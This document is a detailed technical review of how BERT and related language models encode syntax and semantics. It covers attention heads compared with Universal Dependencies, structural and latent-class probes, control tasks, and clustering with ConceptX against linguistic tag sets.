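The clausal average fell by 2.7 points, entirely because of clausal subjects, such as "what she said" in "what she said is true". Without them, it would have risen from about 39.6% to about 41%. The published accuracies for clausal subjects are all multiples of 1/29, so the test set may contain as few as 29 of them. That is too few to show that standard UD fits BERT better for clausal subjects, but the rewritten UD doesn't clearly fit BERT better overall.

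### Universal Dependencies and a rival scheme

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) tested UD's conventions by comparing them with a complete alternative, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which gives function words a larger role. The root of "has chased" is "chased" in UD and "has" in SUD. In "chased … from the room", UD links "chased" directly to "room", whereas SUD links "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room".

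They used a structural probe, which learns a matrix $B$ from annotated sentences so that the distance between two words' representations,

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j) \rVert_2^2$$

approximates the number of links between the words in the tree. A second matrix predicts how far each word is from the root, which indicates the direction of each link. This needs much more training than selecting heads, because the matrices contain thousands of adjustable numbers and an ensemble is just a list of up to four heads.

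Kulmizev and colleagues trained separate probes for UD and SUD on multilingual BERT in 13 languages. The UD probes attached about 3% more of the words correctly at layer 7, and 4% more when the probe could use a weighted average of all layers. The advantage exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. The SUD probes did better in some layers for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, but this difference mostly disappeared in the layers where the probes worked best.

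Tree shape seems to explain much of the difference. SUD inserts function words between content words, which makes its trees taller. The longest path from the root averaged 5.91 links in SUD and 4.20 in UD. UD's advantage was larger in languages where SUD added more height, with a correlation of 0.82. Full parsers built on BERT did almost equally well on the two schemes, at 89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that SUD is not simply harder to learn. But training a parser can change BERT's weights, while the probe can only apply linear maps to fixed representations. The probe may just be worse at recovering tall trees.

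The results can be reconciled with Limisiewicz and colleagues' observation that BERT's treatment of copulas and coordination resembles SUD. The best-fitting convention can differ between constructions, and an average over whole trees includes many prepositions and auxiliaries as well as copulas. Kulmizev and colleagues warn against treating any one scheme's annotations as scientific fact. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) goes further and argues that scoring models on UD can mislead, because UD assumes a universal set of relations and its annotation is inconsistent for rarer constructions such as "the Xer, the Yer".

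### More recent probing work

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored how well a probe recovers each of 42 relations from five models: BERT, the newer masked model ModernBERT, and three models trained in other ways. They used Stanford dependencies, a scheme related to UD. Passive auxiliaries and fixed multiword expressions were among the easiest relations to recover, and adverbial clauses were among the hardest. Adverbial clauses were about as common as passive auxiliaries, so frequency didn't explain the difference.

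Three properties accounted for about 74% of the variation in how well different relations could be recovered from BERT: the typical distance between the linked words, the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the parent words. Recovery was worse when the words were further apart or the parents were more varied. A grammarian applies the same label whether a relation's parents are a handful of similar verbs or thousands of unrelated words. BERT's representations evidently don't generalize as broadly, at least as far as a linear probe can detect. Vigneaux and colleagues caution that BERT may not use the structure their probes recover.

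Probes can also detect distinctions that UD leaves out. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared sentences such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In UD, the embedded subject ("him" or "he") is one link away from its verb in all three. Although the probes were trained on UD distances, they placed the two words closest together in the "think" sentence, further apart in the "see" sentence and furthest apart in the "expect" sentence. This order appeared in most layers of all 13 models tested.

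Chen and Chin explain the pattern with a theory from generative grammar in which sentences are built in units called phases. The differences are modest, roughly 5% to 20% of the baseline distance. The models all predict text from left to right, but similar work by Kennedy in 2025, which Chen and Chin cite, included BERT and RoBERTa.

### Does an attention pattern show what the model uses?

A head may follow a grammatical relation without having much effect on the model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that attention weights were often uncorrelated with other measures of how much each input mattered, and that very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and showed that the alternative weights, even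 when they could be found, did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. These tests used recurrent networks, which read words in sequence, so the results may not carry over to BERT.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence on a masked model. They trained BERT with a term added to the masked-prediction loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words, using links from an automatic parser. They then tested each model on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the grammatical one scored higher.

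| Training after 100,000 steps | Masked-prediction loss | Grammar test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Grammatical attention suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Grammatical attention rewarded | 2.39 | 0.74 |

Suppressing grammatical attention made the model worse at both tasks. In ordinary training, the attention patterns also appeared shortly before a sharp improvement on the grammar test. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT needs these patterns to develop its grammatical abilities. This is the best reply to the sceptics, although the penalty used to suppress the patterns also discourages attention to words that may be informative for other reasons.

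Rewarding the attention patterns didn't improve grammar, and it increased the masked-prediction loss considerably. A closer match to the labels can therefore make a model worse at the task it was trained for. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between the strength of the attention patterns and grammatical ability across training runs that differed only in their random seed. The match between a model's heads and UD is a poor guide to how well the model handles grammar. The same may be true of probe accuracy. Chen and Chin report that *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found it didn't predict performance on tests of this kind across 32 models.

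A head that was important during training may also matter less once the model is finished. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied GPT-2 small, a left-to-right model in which four heads link verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is …", they forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to "bed". They then compared the probabilities of "blooming", which suits the flower, and "made", which suits the bed. On a scale where 1 means the model treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means "bed", the average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject.

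Redirecting four randomly chosen heads had nearly as much effect on these word pairs as redirecting the subject heads, and the difference was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which covered all possible next words, the subject heads had a significantly larger effect. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network also carry information about the subject, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training. Their test covers 48 sentences and one type of relation. If other parts of BERT also carry information about a UD relation, redirecting a head that matches that relation almost perfectly might barely change BERT's predictions.

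## Entity types and semantic roles when BERT's subclasses are not fixed in advance

Studies of attention heads and structural probes start from an annotation scheme and measure how well BERT fits it, so they give little idea of which categories BERT's representations would fall into without one. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) trained a probe with very little labelled information. For example, they labelled phrases only as named entities or not, and the probe divided the entities into classes itself. They then compared these classes with annotators' labels such as person, date and organisation.

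### A probe that chooses its own classes

An ordinary yes-or-no probe computes one score from a representation $x$ and converts it into a probability with the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Latent subclass learning, as Michael and colleagues call their method, computes $N$ scores instead, one for each class:

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i x}\right) = \frac{\sum_i e^{W_i x}}{1+\sum_i e^{W_i x}}$$

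Here $W_i$ holds the weights for class $i$, and $N$ was 32. The 1 in the denominator stands for "not an entity", which always has a score of 0. The class with the highest score is called the phrase's latent class because it appears nowhere in the training data.

Suppose there are only three classes and a phrase has scores of 2, 0 and −1. The exponentials add up to 8.76, so the probability that the phrase is an entity is 8.76/9.76, or 0.90. If it is an entity, the probability that it belongs to the top-scoring class is 7.39/8.76, or 0.84. The training data give the probe a target of 1 or 0 for the first probability, but no target for the second.

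The yes-or-no loss therefore leaves the division into classes open. A single class with a score of 2.17 would also give a probability of 0.90 if all the other scores were very low, so the probe could put every entity in the same class. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues added two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{be} = \log N - H\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, C(x)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{ie} = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\left(C(x)\right)$$

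$C(x)$ is the set of probabilities that the probe assigns to the 32 classes for phrase $x$, and $H$ is entropy. The batch term, $\mathcal{L}_{be}$, is lowest when all the classes are equally common across a batch of training examples. The instance term, $\mathcal{L}_{ie}$, is lowest when each phrase clearly belongs to one class.

Each term has a useless solution when used alone. When Michael and colleagues used only the batch term on named entities, the probe gave nearly every entity about the same probability for all 32 classes, so the classes were equally common but distinguished nothing. With only the instance term, the probe put every entity in one class. With both, it assigned most entities confidently and spread them over the equivalent of seven equally common classes.

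When the two terms have equal weights, minimising their sum is the same as maximising

$$I(x; C) = H\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, C(x)\right) - \mathbb{E}_x\, H\left(C(x)\right)$$

which is the mutual information between phrase and class. The probe is therefore looking for classes that are numerous, fairly even in size and easy to tell apart. These goals compete with the original task. Accuracy at telling entities from other phrases fell from 96% without the two terms to 88% with them.

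The representations came from the 24-layer BERT-large, whose weights stayed fixed. The probe took a weighted average of the layers, combined the tokens of a phrase into one vector and passed it through a small hidden layer. The entities came from OntoNotes, a hand-annotated corpus, and the negative examples were random non-entity noun phrases. In a similar task based on Universal Dependencies, the probe had to distinguish grammatically linked pairs of words from unlinked ones.

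### Scoring many classes at once

B-cubed scores extend precision and recall to a whole set of classes. For each example, precision is the share of examples in its class that have the same curated label, and recall is the share of examples with its label that are in the same class. The final scores are the averages of these values over all examples.

Suppose a test set contains six people and four places. The probe puts three people in one class, and the other three in a second class with all four places. Recall for people is 0.5, because each class holds half of them. Precision is 1 for the three people in the first class and 3/7 for the other three, so the average is 0.71. Places have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.57. As with single features, splitting a label across classes lowers recall, and merging it with other labels lowers precision.

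Normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI) measures whether two labels, $a$ and $b$, fall into the same latent classes more often than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

It is 1 if the labels always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. It shows which labels the probe merges, but it barely changes when the probe splits a label into several classes.

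Diversity, the exponential of the entropy of the class frequencies, is more sensitive to splitting. It can be read as an effective number of classes. Four equally common classes have a diversity of 4, but if one class holds 97% of the examples and three others hold 1% each, the diversity is only 1.2.

### Recoverable labels and salient divisions

Michael and colleagues also trained a probe directly on the curated labels, using the same representations.

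| Probe on BERT-large | Entities: F1 | Entities: effective classes | Dependencies: F1 | Dependencies: effective classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the curated labels | 0.87 | 8.6 | 0.84 | 21.9 |
| Latent classes, both entropy terms | 0.48 | 7.0 | 0.22 | 15.0 |
| Latent classes, neither term | 0.41 | 2.9 | 0.18 | 3.5 |
| One class for everything | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

The latent classes agree with the labels about twice as well as a single class does, but much less well than the supervised probe's predictions do. This comparison may slightly understate the gap, because Michael and colleagues chose the weights of the entropy terms to maximise F1 against the curated labels. In their final runs, which used the same weights for every task, the latent classes scored 0.50 for entities and 0.19 for dependencies.

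Both probes take the same representations as input, so the information that separates the labels must be in those representations. The probes differ in how much their training data indicate which parts of the representation separate the labels. Suppose one coordinate is 10 for names used as subjects and −10 for other names, while a second is 0.1 for persons and −0.1 for places. A supervised probe can learn to ignore the first coordinate and multiply the second by 100. Nothing in a latent-class probe's training particularly favours this solution, because the probe can make confident assignments far more easily by using the first coordinate, where the names are already far apart. The person label can then be recovered from the representation, but the more prominent division is between subjects and other names.

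Neural networks represent some of the things they compute much more strongly than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other a complicated non-linear one. The network classified both perfectly on new data, but in its last hidden layer the simple property explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one only about 5%. This was partly because the network learned the simple property first. When the researchers trained it on the complicated property first, the gap narrowed. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), also found that more prevalent properties took up more of the representation. A model could therefore represent a common distinction more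 strongly than a rare one even if it computes both equally well.

A probe can also work in reverse, predicting representations from labels. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's representations from several sets of known properties, then removed one set at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. In a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But removing the speech sounds from the reverse probe worsened its predictions more than removing the speaker did, so the speaker accounted for less of the representation despite being easier to recover.

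In the smaller BERT model, removing word meanings hurt the predictions more than removing grammatical labels and positions in the syntax tree. Removing the grammar still made the predictions worse, so grammar contributes information that word identity doesn't. Shen and colleagues caution that the ranking depends partly on how many numbers describe each set of properties. They represented word meanings as long vectors, which may have given word meanings an advantage.

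### Control tasks and the debate over supervised probes

A supervised probe's high score may also come from what the probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by assigning each word a random part-of-speech tag. "Dog" might always be a preposition, whatever sentence it appears in. Nothing about English helps to predict these tags, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

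They used ELMo, a language model that predicts the next word in one direction and the previous word in the other.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random tags. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones, a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy on real tags. The probe can get most of its accuracy from each word's identity, which even an untrained network preserves.

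Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to choosing probes for their selectivity. They argued that if the aim is to measure how much information a representation contains about a label, the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the best estimate. They also pointed out that BERT computes its representations from the sentence, so these can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. If no two sentences have identical representations, the representations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentences do.

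This argument makes it less interesting to ask whether information is present, because the answer is the same for any model that keeps its inputs distinct. The remaining question is how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues say this ease of extraction needs a more formal definition. In their experiments, estimates of part-of-speech information were higher for BERT than for word identity in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, BERT's estimates were higher in all eleven, but by 12% at most.

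*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that Hewitt and Liang's random tags are equivalent to the control that Pimentel and colleagues preferred, provided that the control is randomised. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe predicted 74.48% of random tags correctly, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. Accuracy on random tags may depend on the representation as well as the probe, since some representations make it easier than others to identify the word.

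Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a check on whether a representation encodes a property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can read it and how complex a probe needs to be. Salience is a separate question, because even a linear probe can read a label from a direction that accounts for very little of the representation.

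Latent subclass learning avoids most of the memorisation problem. The probe is trained without the label "date", so it can't memorise which phrases are dates. If one of its classes consists mostly of dates, that is good evidence that dates are distinct in the representations. Word identity doesn't explain the results either, because when Michael and colleagues gave the probe only BERT's input layer, where a word has the same representation in every sentence, its classes had almost no association with the curated labels.

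### Broader and cross-cutting entity classes

Agreement with the entity labels varied enormously from label to label.

| Label | BERT-large: F1 | ELMo: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On BERT, the probe grouped three labels into one class: people, nationalities, and geopolitical entities such as countries and cities. Masked prediction might encourage this grouping, because "Merkel", "Germany" and "the Germans" could all fill the gap in "___ rejected the proposal". Michael and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other sentences would favour separating the three types.

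OntoNotes labels cardinal numbers ("three", "4,200") separately from ordinals ("third"), but the probe grouped cardinals up to about seven with the ordinals rather than with larger cardinals. This division may partly reflect spelling, since writers tend to spell out small numbers and ordinals and use digits for large numbers. Masking is an unlikely cause, because the same grouping appeared on ELMo, which is not trained with masking.

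Michael and colleagues suggest that events, laws and languages did badly because identifying them takes specialised knowledge. The method may also be responsible. A class containing 1% of the entities adds little to the entropy that the batch term rewards, so training does little to make the probe create one for a rare label.

In the dependency task, the probe tended to group determiners, possessives, adjectives, prepositions and the first parts of compounds, which all come before the noun they attach to. Some attention heads similarly link both determiners and adjectives to their nouns. The subjects and objects of verbs formed another group, although UD labels them differently.

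Michael and colleagues also report plausible groups of phrase types, such as one for complete clauses. These groups deserve less confidence because the BERT-large probe was only 61% accurate at distinguishing real phrases from arbitrary stretches of text, where guessing would be about 50% accurate.

### Semantic roles split into finer classes

A semantic role describes how a phrase takes part in an event. In "Mary sold the car to John", the PropBank scheme labels "Mary" as ARG0, "the car" as ARG1 and "John" as ARG2. ARG0 is usually the one who acts and ARG1 the thing acted on, but their exact meanings depend on the verb. The ARG0 of "sell" is a seller, while the ARG0 of "fear" is someone who is afraid. PropBank also has labels for negation, modal verbs, and modifiers of time and place.

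The curated role labels have a diversity of 8.7, and the latent classes on BERT-large had one of 18.7.

| Role | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| ARG0 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| ARG1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Negation | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| ARG2 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

If a probe splits a label evenly into $k$ classes, its recall is $1/k$. We would expect a recall of 0.17 for ARG0 if the probe had split it into about six equal classes, and 0.09 for ARG1 if it had split it into about eleven. Michael and colleagues link the splitting to how the meanings of these roles change from verb to verb. Some other annotation schemes, such as frame semantics, use more specific roles. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) found that the choice of role scheme substantially affected the results of supervised probes on multilingual BERT, so roles from different schemes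 are not interchangeable.

However, the classes that contain ARG0 also mix in other labels. With a precision of 0.52, nearly half of the examples that share a class with a typical ARG0 are labelled differently. Even random classes would give a common label fairly high precision, because their precision equals the label's share of all examples. The nPMI scores are better evidence, since they show that the probe tended to separate ARG0 from ARG1. Position probably helped, because ARG0 is usually just to the left of the verb and ARG1 just to the right. The probe mostly grouped together modifiers and higher-numbered arguments, which often come later in the sentence.

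The overall F1 for roles was 0.24, compared with 0.26 on BERT's input layer. On the input layer, the probe formed only 2.8 effective classes, which raised its recall without making the classes informative. Here too, F1 penalises a finer division more than a crude one.

Some of the splitting comes from the entropy terms, which reward the probe for using many classes. In coreference, where the task is to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the only positive label is "yes", yet the BERT-large probe produced 15.6 effective classes. But the entropy terms can't create divisions that the representations don't support. With the same settings, the probe formed only 1.6 effective classes for coreference on the input layer. For a dataset of relations between people and organisations, it formed only 3.9 on BERT-large, compared with 24.8 in the curated labels. So the exact figure of 18.7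 means little, but BERT's representations of verbs' arguments do seem to fall into more separable groups than PropBank's labels distinguish.

### Why ELMo's better score for persons doesn't isolate masking

ELMo's F1 for persons is 0.81, against 0.48 for BERT-large, but this gap may not be due to the training objective, because the models differ in other ways. ELMo uses recurrent layers, BERT uses attention, and they were trained on different text. Michael and colleagues point to the tokenizer, which in BERT splits rare words into pieces. Many names are rare, and a model that receives a surname as three fragments may be slower to develop a common representation for persons. ELMo instead builds its representation of each whole word from its characters.

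To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to train two models with the same architecture, tokenizer and text, and mask the input of only one. Existing results suggest that the objective isn't decisive, because masked models differ so much from one another.

| Model | Trained by masking | Entities: F1 | Dependencies: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | No | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | Yes | 0.50 | 0.19 |
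| BERT-base | Yes | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| ALBERT-large | Yes | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | Yes | 0.37 | 0.35 |

ALBERT is a variant of BERT with fewer parameters. ELMo and BERT-large did equally well on entities as a whole, and ELMo's results on dependencies fell within the range of the masked models' results.

### What a latent-class probe can miss

Michael and colleagues say their test has high specificity but low power. A class that matches a label is strong evidence that the label is salient, but a missing class is only weak evidence that it isn't, because the probe may have found a different division with an equally low loss. They trained five probes for each task and selected the one that agreed best with the others. They report that the main patterns appeared in all five, so the patterns didn't come from a single lucky run, though they could still reflect a bias that all five runs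 share.

The classes the probe finds depend on several choices. The entropy terms set how strongly it favours many classes of similar size. Michael and colleagues used the smallest hidden layer that kept at least 97% of the best yes-or-no performance. This reduces memorisation, but a probe of that size was sometimes much less accurate than a larger one, even when they trained it on the full labels. The classes also depend on the yes-or-no task. When they ignored the direction of dependency links, the effective number of classes on BERT-large rose from 11.2 to 18.5. Different negative examples might change the classes too, because a distinction that helps to tell entities from ordinary noun phrases may not help to tell them from verbs.

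In his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov called the method an isolated effort to free probing from properties researchers have chosen beforehand. *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations* (2022) groups it with unsupervised methods. However, the method still needs someone to label which phrases are entities, while clustering BERT's representations directly does not.

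Probing does not show whether the model uses a category. In an experiment Belinkov describes, Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's representations and measured how much worse its word predictions became. Erasing a property that a probe could predict accurately did not always make the word predictions much worse.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compared what a probe can read with what affects the loss over the course of training. They took the $k$ directions that a linear probe uses to read a label from a $d$-dimensional representation and calculated $\pi$, the share of the loss's squared gradient that lies along them. The gradient measures how much small changes in the representation affect the loss. They then calculated

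$$\mathrm{CE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d} - \log_2 \frac{\pi_c}{k_c/d}$$

where $k/d$ is the share expected for random directions and the subscript $c$ marks a control task with random labels. A positive value means that the loss is especially sensitive to the directions that carry the label.

In a model with a billion parameters, this value peaked for named-entity labels within roughly the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, then declined but stayed above zero. Probe accuracy usually kept rising or levelled off, so a label can remain easy to recover after the loss has become less sensitive to the directions that encode it. These models predict text from left to right, and the timing may differ in a masked model.

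## Word clusters compared with linguistic tag sets, before and after training on labels

Researchers can also cluster a model's representations first and use labels only afterwards, to interpret the clusters. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) did this for seven models in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, using a method they call ConceptX. Each cluster is a group of word occurrences with similar representations, which they treat as something the model may have learned.

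### How ConceptX forms and labels its clusters

Sajjad and colleagues started with 250,000 sentences from news articles. They dropped words that occurred fewer than ten times and kept at most ten occurrences of each remaining word, which left about 25,000 different words in ten contexts each. Each model computed a representation of every occurrence at every layer. The word "bank" therefore has ten representations per layer, which can fall into different clusters if the model represents river banks differently from lenders.

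The clustering algorithm begins with every occurrence in a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time. It always picks the pair whose merger adds least to the squared distances between points and the centres of their clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the added distance is

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert_2^2$$

where $|A|$ is the number of occurrences in $A$. The algorithm stops when 1,000 clusters are left, so the average cluster holds 250 occurrences. Sajjad and colleagues settled on 1,000 by trial and error, because one standard method for choosing the number led to a mass of tiny clusters and another recommended just ten. The trends across layers were similar with 600.

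This procedure would produce fairly fine clusters from almost any model. If two centres are a distance of 1 apart, merging a single occurrence into a cluster of 100 adds 0.99, but merging two clusters of 100 adds 50. Large clusters therefore tend to stay separate, and a big category like "noun" would probably be split across many clusters even if the model represented nouns similarly. The Penn Treebank has only 48 tags, so 1,000 clusters can't each correspond to a whole tag.

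Sajjad and colleagues compared the clusters with several sets of categories:

- part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank
- 73 semantic tags, such as "person" and "month of year"
- tags for a word's place in a phrase, such as the start of a noun phrase
- 1,272 CCG supertags, which describe what a word can combine with grammatically
- groups of related words from the dictionary database WordNet and from LIWC, a psychological word list
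- properties of spelling, such as capital letters, suffixes and shared sequences of letters

The grammatical and semantic tags for the news sentences came from BERT-based taggers trained on hand-annotated text. The taggers were 94.9% to 96.9% accurate on their test data, so even a cluster that perfectly matched a tag would probably contain a few mislabelled words.

### Overall matches and word fragments

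A cluster counts as a match if it overlaps by at least 90% with a category in any of these sets. Averaged over layers, 47.2% of clusters matched for BERT-cased (which keeps capital letters), 50.1% for RoBERTa and 72.4% for XLM-R. XLNet had the lowest figure, at 43.6%.

XLM-R's high score doesn't necessarily mean it has learned more grammar. A multilingual model shares its token vocabulary among many languages, so it splits English words into more pieces. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer, for example, produced 13% more tokens from the news data than BERT-cased's. In the lower layers, words that share a piece tend to have similar representations, whatever they mean. One cluster in layer 2 of BERT-cased consists of words containing "ace". The categories include shared letter sequences, so clusters like this count as matches. Such clusters accounted for up to 48% of clusters. Among XLM-R's clusters,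 25% matched a suffix, compared with 1% of BERT-cased's.

Sajjad and colleagues suggest that multilingual models also learn more about language because their training task is harder. The part-of-speech results give this some support, since 26% of multilingual BERT's clusters matched a tag, compared with 13% of BERT-cased's. But spelling could also contribute to these matches. A cluster of words that share the piece "ed" will consist largely of past-tense verbs and participles, whether or not the model groups verbs by tense.

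XLNet is the only one of the seven models not trained by masking; it learns to predict the tokens of a text one at a time in randomly chosen orders. Its overall match was 3.6 points below BERT-cased's, but on parts of speech alone it scored 17%, above BERT-cased. The overall gap is small compared with the 25 points between BERT-cased and XLM-R, which are both masked models. XLNet also differs from BERT in its training text and tokenizer. These results give no reason to think that masking makes clusters match the labels better or worse.

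Models whose clusters match the tag sets better don't necessarily perform better either. Sajjad and colleagues point out that XLNet outperforms BERT on a standard set of language-understanding tasks, although fewer of its clusters match.

### Why the test measures purity

The 90% could be a share of the cluster or of the human category. The formula that Sajjad and colleagues give divides the number of shared words by $J$, the number of words in the human category, but they can't have calculated it that way. Suppose 10,000 of the 25,000 words are nouns. A cluster of 250 occurrences contains at most 250 different words, so even if all of them were nouns, it would cover at most 2.5% of the category. Many clusters did match common parts of speech, which would be nearly impossible under this formula.

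Their own appendix gives an example that fits the other reading. A cluster containing only "good" and "great" would match "adjective", they explain, because over 90% of the words in the cluster are adjectives. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, a companion paper by the same group, state the criterion as 90% of the cluster's tokens. A later paper from the group, by Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, also divides by the size of the cluster. The test is almost certainly

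$$\frac{|c \cap z|}{|c|} \ge 0.9$$

where $c$ is the cluster and $z$ is the human category.

This test measures purity, or precision, and ignores recall. If the data contain 50,000 occurrences of proper nouns, a cluster of 250 occurrences of footballers' surnames has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.005, so it matches. A cluster that contains all 500 occurrences of a rarer tag along with 100 other words has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.83, so it doesn't match. Finer clusters are therefore more likely to match than broader ones. The dependency accuracy that Limisiewicz and colleagues used for attention heads has the opposite bias, since it measures recall.

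For BERT-cased, 47.2% of clusters lie almost entirely inside a human-defined category. This figure doesn't measure how many of the categories BERT has learned, or whether any category forms a single group.

Hawasly and colleagues added a second score, coverage, which is the share of tags that at least one cluster matches. Coverage shows whether the matches are concentrated in a few tags, but it doesn't measure recall either. One pure cluster of ice-hockey teams would be enough for "proper noun" to count as covered, even if every other proper noun were scattered among mixed clusters.

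### Merging the tags

The Penn Treebank has six verb tags, which depend on tense and form, and four noun tags. Sajjad and colleagues merged tags like these into nine broad categories, left the remaining tags as they were, and repeated the comparison. They similarly merged the 73 semantic tags into about 15.

| Model | Part of speech: original (%) | Part of speech: merged (%) | Semantic: original (%) | Semantic: merged (%) | All categories: original (%) | All categories: merged (%) |
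|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-cased | 13 | 42 | 7 | 15 | 47.2 | 61.5 |
| BERT-uncased | 16 | 43 | 9 | 18 | 50.4 | 63.6 |
| Multilingual BERT | 26 | 53 | 16 | 26 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| XLM-R | 24 | 47 | 11 | 21 | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| RoBERTa | 18 | 43 | 10 | 20 | 50.1 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT | 17 | 42 | 9 | 17 | 51.6 | 64.0 |
| XLNet | 17 | 39 | 10 | 18 | 43.6 | 55.3 |

Part-of-speech matches roughly doubled or more for every model, and more than tripled for BERT-cased. Semantic matches also roughly doubled, except in multilingual BERT, where they rose by about 60%. The overall figures rose much less, by 9 to 14 points. BERT-cased gained 29 points on parts of speech but only 14.3 overall, so at least half of the clusters that newly matched a part of speech must already have matched something else, such as a WordNet category.

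These increases also confirm that the test divides by cluster size. Under the formula as printed, merging two tags with no words in common could never create a match. If a cluster contained 40% of one tag's words and 70% of another's, it would contain between 40% and 70% of the merged category's words. Dividing by cluster size allows merging to create a match, because the two tags' shares of the cluster add up. For example, a cluster that is 50% past-tense verbs and 45% gerunds matches neither tag, but it is 95% verbs.

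Merging tags can only increase the number of matches. If all 48 tags were merged into one, every cluster would match. Sajjad and colleagues conclude that the models often learn a coarse version of the grammatical hierarchy, and the size of the increase makes this plausible. But some increase was bound to happen, and merging the same tags at random into groups of similar sizes would show how much of the increase depends on grammar.

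Merged tags do help explain individual mismatches. One unmatched cluster consists of verbs with related meanings in the past tense, the present tense and the "-ing" form. The model grouped these verbs by meaning, whereas the Penn Treebank divides verbs by form, so the cluster spans several tags. Merging those tags into a single "verb" category makes the cluster a match, because a cluster only has to fall within one label and can leave out verbs with other meanings.

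### A cluster of places and their adjectives

Merging tags doesn't help with every unmatched cluster. One cluster from Sajjad and colleagues contains geopolitical entities and their adjectives, such as "France" and "French". If it had 150 occurrences of place names and 100 of adjectives, the largest part-of-speech category would be proper nouns, at 60%. Merging all the noun tags would leave that share unchanged, well short of 90%. The semantic tags also separate these words, with one tag for places such as "Japan" and another for origins such as "Parisian".

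The cluster is still easy to describe as countries, cities and the words for things that come from them. Masked prediction could well encourage this grouping. "France" and "French" usually can't fill the same gap, but both make "Paris", "Macron" and "euros" more likely elsewhere in the sentence. Nobody has tested this explanation, though the latent-class probe of Michael and colleagues also grouped nationalities with countries and cities.

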